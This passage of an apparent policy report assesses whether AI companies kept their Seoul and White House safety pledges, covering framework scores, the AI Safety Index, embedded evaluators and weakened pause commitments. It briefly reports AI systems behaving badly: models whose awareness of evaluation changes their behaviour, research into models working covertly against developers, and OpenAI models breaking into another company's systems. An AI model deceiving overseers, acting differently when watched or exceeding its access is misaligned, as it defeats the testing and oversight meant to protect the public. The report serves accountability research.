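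### The signatories that published nothing

Six signatories have not published a framework: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Inflection had lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the official list three days before the deadline, though Nvidia joined on the same day and published its framework ten days later.

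Some of the six may have unpublished frameworks. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Sharing a framework only with that office would help the regulator but would not fulfil the Seoul commitment to publish it.

Two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed and have not published frameworks either. Signing therefore made no visible difference to whether these five Chinese companies published one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Zhipu (now Z.ai) a D- for safety frameworks, and DeepSeek and Alibaba an F. The gap is small, and one group's grades for three companies cannot show that the pledge caused it.

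DeepSeek and Alibaba had made commitments through China's industry alliance in December 2024, but these did not include publishing a framework. The Future of Life Institute judged that China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, along with its voluntary national standards, gave the two companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies in some areas. A promise to the British and South Korean governments may have added little pressure.

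This cannot explain why Mistral, a French company, missed a deadline set for a summit in Paris. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI all received failing overall grades from the institute in July 2026. Mistral had signed the commitments without publishing a framework, DeepSeek had done neither, and xAI had done both. The grades cover much more than frameworks, so they don't measure the effect of the pledge, but they suggest that a signature is a poor guide to how careful a company is.

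The pledge looks more effective when the comparison covers all developers. Neither METR nor Zhu lists a framework from a company that never signed. Of the 20 signatories, three had a framework just before Seoul and 12 had one nine months later, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which didn't sign, still had none. Companies that expected to publish may have been more willing to sign, but that doesn't explain why so many published in the same fortnight.

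### Do the frameworks contain what the companies promised?

Soon after the pledge, the online forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* complained that people noticed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what was in them. Counting frameworks also ignores their contents. METR checked each framework for common elements, three of which correspond directly to the second and fourth Seoul promises. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the strength of the same twelve companies' commitments on 65 criteria. The table combines the two sets of results.

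| Company | Thresholds | When to stop deployment | When to stop development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
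| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Six companies have all three elements, which is half of those that published frameworks and 30% of those that signed the pledge. Nvidia, Naver and Cohere published frameworks without capability thresholds, although these were central to the pledge.

METR's test is fairly generous because it records only whether an element is present, not how firmly the company commits to it. Stelling and colleagues looked for a clear policy of halting work when safeguards fall short. The highest score they gave was 50%, which four companies got. OpenAI would halt development at its highest threshold but had no policy for withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic would pause training of more capable models but used weaker language about models it had already deployed. Meta would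 stop only if its model "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. The other eight companies got 25% or less. They include Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft, which have all three elements on METR's list.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues divided them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for covering it partially, 50% for covering it moderately but with important gaps, and 100% only for covering it in an exemplary way. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

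For example, one criterion is whether the company has defined a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, for every kind of risk it covers. A description in words is enough. Meta scored 75%, the highest mark, by listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50% because it gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage) but set no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and declined to set a tolerance for models that become misaligned.

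A related criterion requires companies to state a probability as well as a severity. For instance, a company could meet it by promising to accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. No company scored above 10% on this criterion. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give the probability at which it would stop. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much risk OpenAI would accept, since almost any powerful model has some chance of contributing to a disaster.

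Companies did even worse at explaining how they chose their tolerances. So although Meta scored 75% on the first criterion, it scored 22% for setting a tolerance, 27% for risk analysis as a whole, and 21% overall.

### What the scores show

The median score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. This is evidence against the claim that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one company has already made each of them. It does not prove that a single company could manage them all, or that the companies making them keep them.

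The gap was widest in governance, where a company that adopted its peers' best practices would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. G42 was the only company with a dedicated management committee for these risks, and Anthropic the only one with a clearly described executive in charge of them. OpenAI had a board committee that could review decisions and a board that could reverse them. Other companies could copy these arrangements without any advance in AI research, and the signatories had promised at Seoul to assign such responsibilities.

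Risk analysis is harder to improve by copying, since a company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would still score only 39%. This is partly because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks, but companies could be more exact. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for setting thresholds in numbers, often relying on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement at Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is more measurable: a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

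The companies had also agreed to seek input from trusted outsiders on thresholds. Almost all of them scored 0% on seeking outside guidance about their risk tolerance, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. Some may have consulted governments privately, but they did not describe this in their frameworks.

### Room for discretion

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development. It was often unclear who had the final say. A company that says it "may" delay a model that crosses a threshold can release that model anyway and still comply with its framework.

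Some companies also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider how much their own model would add to the risk from other companies' models. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. These provisions protect a careful company from losing business to a less careful one, but the Seoul text contains no such exception. If every company can relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least cautious developer could set the standard for all of them.

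Flexible wording can also be defended, because companies are writing rules for abilities that their models do not yet have, and a badly chosen threshold could halt harmless work or miss a real danger. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic for this reason. On some criteria, they also give companies credit for outside audits, since an auditor could check a company's conduct even where its public promises are loose.

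Technical uncertainty is a better explanation for vague thresholds than for vague procedures. Anthropic scored 100% on how often it tests its models, for specifying both a period of time and an increase in effective computing power. Naver, near the bottom of the overall table, scored 90% on the same measure for promising a test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Both companies showed that a precise promise was possible, though they have since replaced these rules.

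### What the scores leave out

A company could keep all eight Seoul promises and still score well below 100%, because the criteria are more demanding than the Seoul text. Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria as an ideal drawn from industries with decades of experience.

They also scored only documents, so a company that ignores an excellent framework would still get a high mark. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria don't measure whether a commitment is wise either, so a company can earn credit for defining a threshold even if it is dangerously high.

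SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this, but G42 may have scored higher because its framework reflects their ideas about what a framework should contain. The scores are also out of date for several companies, including Anthropic, which published a substantially different framework in February 2026.

Companies' rankings depend on the assessment method. SaferAI's study placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Assessors agree more about what is missing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also found that companies lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for safeguards.

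### Did companies explain their changes?

At Seoul, the companies reserved the right to change their approach but promised to be open about changes and to give their reasons in public updates. Zhu tested part of this promise by tracing individual commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. For each change to what a company had promised, he checked whether readers would learn of it from the company's own account of the revision.

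xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 such changes. The companies' accounts did not mention 30% of them even in general terms, and another 34% appeared only vaguely. When Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve, for example, it told readers that it was "adjusting the update cadence", which did not reveal that reviews could become half as frequent.

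These percentages depend on how finely a document is divided. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, the combined figure fell from 64% to 49%. An AI model did the first round of coding, and the coding was least consistent across repeated rounds on whether a company had announced a change. Some companies do better than the totals suggest. Anthropic, for example, has published marked-up copies showing every change for five of its revisions.

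Companies have also changed frameworks without issuing a new version. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework with an altered file under the same version number, without publishing an explanation of what had changed. The Seoul signatories had defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or" from its description of the models its framework covers, so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled the most advanced ones.

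## Who checks whether the pledges are kept?

No single body checks whether AI developers keep their promises. Government institutes test some models before release, and the OECD publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire. A campaign group grades the leading developers twice a year. Since the second half of 2026, outside researchers have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. All of these checks depend heavily on what companies choose to show. The same was true of the scores that Wang and colleagues gave the White House signatories and of the trackers that count safety frameworks.

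| Who looks | At what | With whose permission | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American government institutes | Models, usually before release | The developer's | Results for some models |
| OECD | A company's answers to a questionnaire | The company's, which writes the answers | The answers |
| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, news reports and a survey | Nobody's, except for the survey | Grades and the evidence behind them |
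| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Internal models, data and some staff | The developer's | Reports, after the developer's redactions |

### Government testers

At Bletchley in November 2023, nine developers agreed that governments should help to test new models before release. The following April, Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that three of the four leading laboratories (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute access for such tests. Only the fourth, Google DeepMind, had allowed anything close to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on the record that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The Bletchley agreement set no date for the tests to begin, so the companies could argue that they had broken no promise.

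Access improved later that year. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models before and after release. The US and UK institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. Each ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of how well its safeguards worked. They did not publish the detailed technical report that let outsiders examine their methods until 19 November, four weeks after the release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

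OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both governments' institutes, and that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. Testers who see a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in training, have a better chance of finding a problem while the company can still fix it easily. But OpenAI says it began giving outsiders early checkpoints with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, before it had promised anything to the White House or at Bletchley. The pledges may therefore explain why governments joined the testers, but they can't explain why OpenAI began to use outside testers.

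Access has also been uneven. Google told Time in August 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after releasing it that March. A year later the White House was still discussing its own scheme for reviewing models before release.

These tests give the institutes no power to stop a release. When the American government wanted to halt Anthropic's Fable 5, days after the model's public launch in June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive. The tests also cover only what a model can do and how easily people can get around its safeguards. Testers who see only the model can't tell whether the company then follows its own safety framework.

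### The Hiroshima questionnaire

Companies can report to the OECD on how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code. They answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, secure their systems, deal with incidents and label AI-made content. The OECD then posts the answers online.

Twenty organisations had filed by September 2025, when the OECD published its first analysis of the answers. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several Japanese technology companies and some much smaller organisations. Meta and xAI had not filed.

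Nobody compares the answers with a company's internal records. Tarn, the hypothetical company, could truthfully report that it tests whether each frontier model can help with biological weapons, without mentioning that its testers had too little time to finish. The questionnaire is still useful for comparing companies, since they all answer the same questions. Each company's answers are also a dated public statement that an employee or journalist could later show to be false.

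### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The grades are:

| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
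| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
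| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's staff chose the indicators and collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from system cards, company policies, research papers and press reports. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. Reviewers could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute converted the letters into numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0), averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, and averaged the six areas to get the overall score.

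Overall scores are rounded down to a letter grade, so a small difference can change the grade. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI, which had a C+ in the previous edition, missed it by 0.02. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts broadly agreed on a C or split between B and D.

The five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that did not. More careful companies may be more willing to answer questions. But not answering also lowers a company's grade directly, because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and it leaves reviewers without evidence that might have helped the company. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

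Most of the Index assesses how well companies behave, whether or not they promised to, so an F does not mean that a company broke a pledge. One finding that does concern pledges is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous limits, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. This is among the Index's most dependable findings, since anyone can confirm it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

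The institute is an advocacy group, which is the obvious objection to its assessment. It organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement, but a company could reasonably refuse and still test its models carefully. Companies get credit for cooperating with the institute or its campaigns on two of the 37 indicators, this one and the survey. Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation.

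In the institute's defence, it leaves the grading to the panel and publishes the evidence the panel used, so a company that thinks its grade is unfair can point to the mistake. Two indicators can't account for the gap between Anthropic and Mistral. SaferAI's study of safety frameworks also put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. That agreement is weaker support for the grades than it looks, because the Index borrows SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence when grading safety frameworks. The grades are most useful for separating the top three companies from the bottom three, and for following one company over several editions.

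### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would gain work if companies accepted the argument for embedded evaluators, but the Hugging Face example is a good one.

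In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a month-long pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started.

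Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and Anthropic decides what falls within them.

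METR began work at Anthropic on 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That was before Amodei's commitment and well before the White House Accord, so neither promise can explain why the work began, though they may have widened METR's access. By 29 October METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work and had held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

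The first results came out on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Because of the redactions, the public could not check much of METR's reasoning.

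METR also compared what Anthropic had published with what it had kept private. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a judgement no outsider could have reached from the public report alone.

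METR had criticised Anthropic before, in a review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and wrote a second review to cover the changes. An outside reviewer can thus improve what a company publishes, though that is a smaller change than altering how it builds models.

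In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges thinks many of its evaluators would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

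METR's willingness to publish awkward findings is a fair answer to the first point, but not to the last. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

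### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming four organisations with separate tasks:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gives models a reason to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.
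- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI also expects it to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training.

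Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. This work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to check whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

OpenAI can ask assessors to redact confidential information and to delay publication. Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe these limits as an essential part of the agreement.

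Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a stricter limit. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results about such models. The public report will cover only released models, so it would leave out any finding that the internal model deceives its users. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

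Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Other researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

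Mowshowitz concludes that the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitment under the White House Accord but not Altman's earlier and stronger promise. That seems right for now, but Altman set no deadline, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI could still keep that promise.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have serious reasons to keep some information private, above all about security. A description of how a developer protects its model weights could help someone steal them, and details of a test for dangerous capabilities could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic argues that evaluators should see this material on the public's behalf and publish their evidence and conclusions.

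Every evaluator with access also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

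These risks justify controlling where evaluators work more than restricting what they conclude. Anthropic and OpenAI already have evaluators use company equipment on company premises. An evaluator can also leave out how to steal a company's model weights and still report that the company broke its promise to restrict access to them. If the company hasn't yet fixed the weakness, delaying publication by a few weeks would protect it better than a permanent redaction.

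Anthropic said its redactions in November were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so security was again not the stated reason. This has some merit as a safety argument, because faster rivals might leave everyone less time for precautions, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same thing. Anthropic decides which passages qualify, so readers have to trust METR's account of what is missing.

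### What nobody outside can see

Protecting model weights was one of the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, but outsiders can still see little of how companies do it. The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies' spending on this protection because they rarely disclose enough, and none of the four projects at OpenAI covers it.

Evaluators also have trouble seeing how a company makes its decisions. If managers shorten a test to meet a launch date, the evidence may be in a private message or a conversation in a corridor. OpenAI's assessors can't read the messages, and an employee who wants to tell Apollo about the conversation may need OpenAI's approval first. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, so even an evaluator with full access to a model may not see how it behaves without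 that awareness.

A finding may also have no consequences. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may achieve little if their results have little influence on development decisions. None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to delay a release.

Evaluators who joined Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 did not see how those companies worked before the pledges of 2023 and 2024. At that time, outsiders mostly tested models and saw little of the companies themselves.

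## Do safety promises hold when keeping them is costly?

Developers have mostly kept safety promises when the burden was limited and they could bear it alone. When keeping a promise might have made them fall behind competitors, they have usually rewritten it or interpreted it narrowly. Anthropic added stronger safeguards in May 2025 because its policy required them, but nine months later it gave up its general promise to pause. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, but only after its models had broken into another company's systems.

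### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, interprets the first version the same way in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic allowed exceptions to this rule, such as an emergency in which a reckless actor was about to cause a catastrophe.

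Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The new promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, which for now means roughly those that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one. They apply in two situations:

1. Anthropic has a clear lead. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
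2. Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safeguards. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover a close race in which even one competitor is careless. If Anthropic and three rivals were within two months of one another, and two of the rivals had excellent safeguards, the third's carelessness would still free Anthropic to proceed. Anthropic would have to explain its decision in a public Risk Report. If the comparison with rivals played a major part in that decision, its board and a separate body of trustees would also have to approve it.

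Anthropic has therefore replaced much of a promise to stop with promises to publish and explain, which are far easier to keep. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

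Whether this argument holds depends on how long the pause is compared with the developer's lead. If a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless one, a two-month pause leaves it four months ahead. A one-year pause leaves it six months behind, and by then it may also have lost customers and staff.

In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited practical difficulties. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently say the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to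 meet them easily, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, writing that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. But the problem is serious, because a company has a reason to avoid finding a danger if the penalty for doing so would be ruinous.

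Critics reply that the promise was meant to hold under exactly this pressure. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate rules that cut into returns. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them now give no weight to any lab's safety promises.

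Anthropic may not have broken its promise, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and did so before finding that any model required a pause. But a promise to pause gives outsiders little assurance if the company can withdraw it when a pause starts to look likely.

The argument about careless rivals is also stronger against long pauses than short ones. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to pause for up to two months whatever its competitors did. It acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which pausing alone made the world less safe, "has not yet arisen". Any developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

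### The other three companies

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, ruled out further development of any model that still posed a "Critical" risk after safeguards. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. It also allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. Critics of that clause included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025).

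To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than critics sometimes imply, but they become weak when a rival is very careless. Once one company has released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, a second such model may add little to the total risk, and OpenAI could easily have stronger safeguards than the first company.

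| Company | Earlier promise | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Delay if it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards (2026) |
| OpenAI | Stop developing a model that remains Critical after safeguards (2023) | Halt until it has specified safeguards, with room to lower them if a rival has weaker ones (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold, or add further checks, if safeguards are not ready (2024) | Its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones (2025) |
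| Meta | Stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe it cannot prevent (February 2025) | Models that only match the frontier no longer covered (by March 2025) |

Google DeepMind's promise to pause was never firm, since even the first version let the company run more precise tests instead. Meta's original commitment applied only to models that would "uniquely" enable a harm, so it did not cover a model if a rival had already released one that could do the same harm.

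Axios reported that reviewers for the AI Safety Index called the four companies' revisions "moving the goalposts". The changes do not prove that any company would have broken its older promise, but none of the four now has an unconditional promise to stop that it would be embarrassed to break.

### Safety reports that came late

A system card costs little to write compared with training a model. Developers lose more by holding back a finished model until the tests and the card are ready, while competitors launch theirs.

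Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Anyone could use the model, but Google called the release experimental and said a report would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

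Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text set a deadline for publishing such a report, so Google could argue that it had kept to their wording. But a report published after launch can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in its first weeks, or let outsiders object before the release.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, the day before it published its new framework, and said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The White House commitments probably did not require one. In 2023 OpenAI had promised reports on models more powerful than the industry's frontier, and it already had models stronger than GPT-4.1. Critics still wanted a report because the model was much better at coding than its predecessor. A month later OpenAI published some test results for it on a new web page.

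xAI had a weaker excuse. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and promoted it as the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly claim that the model fell short of the frontier. The model card appeared on 20 August, six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but until then nobody outside could read the results.

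Testing itself can also suffer. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* recounts an anonymous source's claim to the Washington Post that OpenAI planned the party for GPT-4o's May 2024 launch before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," the source said. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. Even if OpenAI had published a system card on time, the testing it described could have been rushed.

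### Promises that companies read narrowly

xAI set itself one of the few numerical limits in any safety framework. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model for writing code. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, thinks the danger of losing control may be greater with such models, because they act on computer systems with less supervision. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit.

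Google had promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, then said it had done more evaluations. A week later it published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, people used it for seven days before Google published the model's evaluation.

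In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for hacking ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for models at that level that the company uses widely in-house. OpenAI argued that these safeguards applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

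The wording gives this argument only a little support. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk from a High-rated model, but does not make it a condition for requiring the safeguards. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the text was unambiguous. No outside body could settle the dispute before the model shipped. In all three cases, the company interpreted its own rule after it had a product to sell.

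### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

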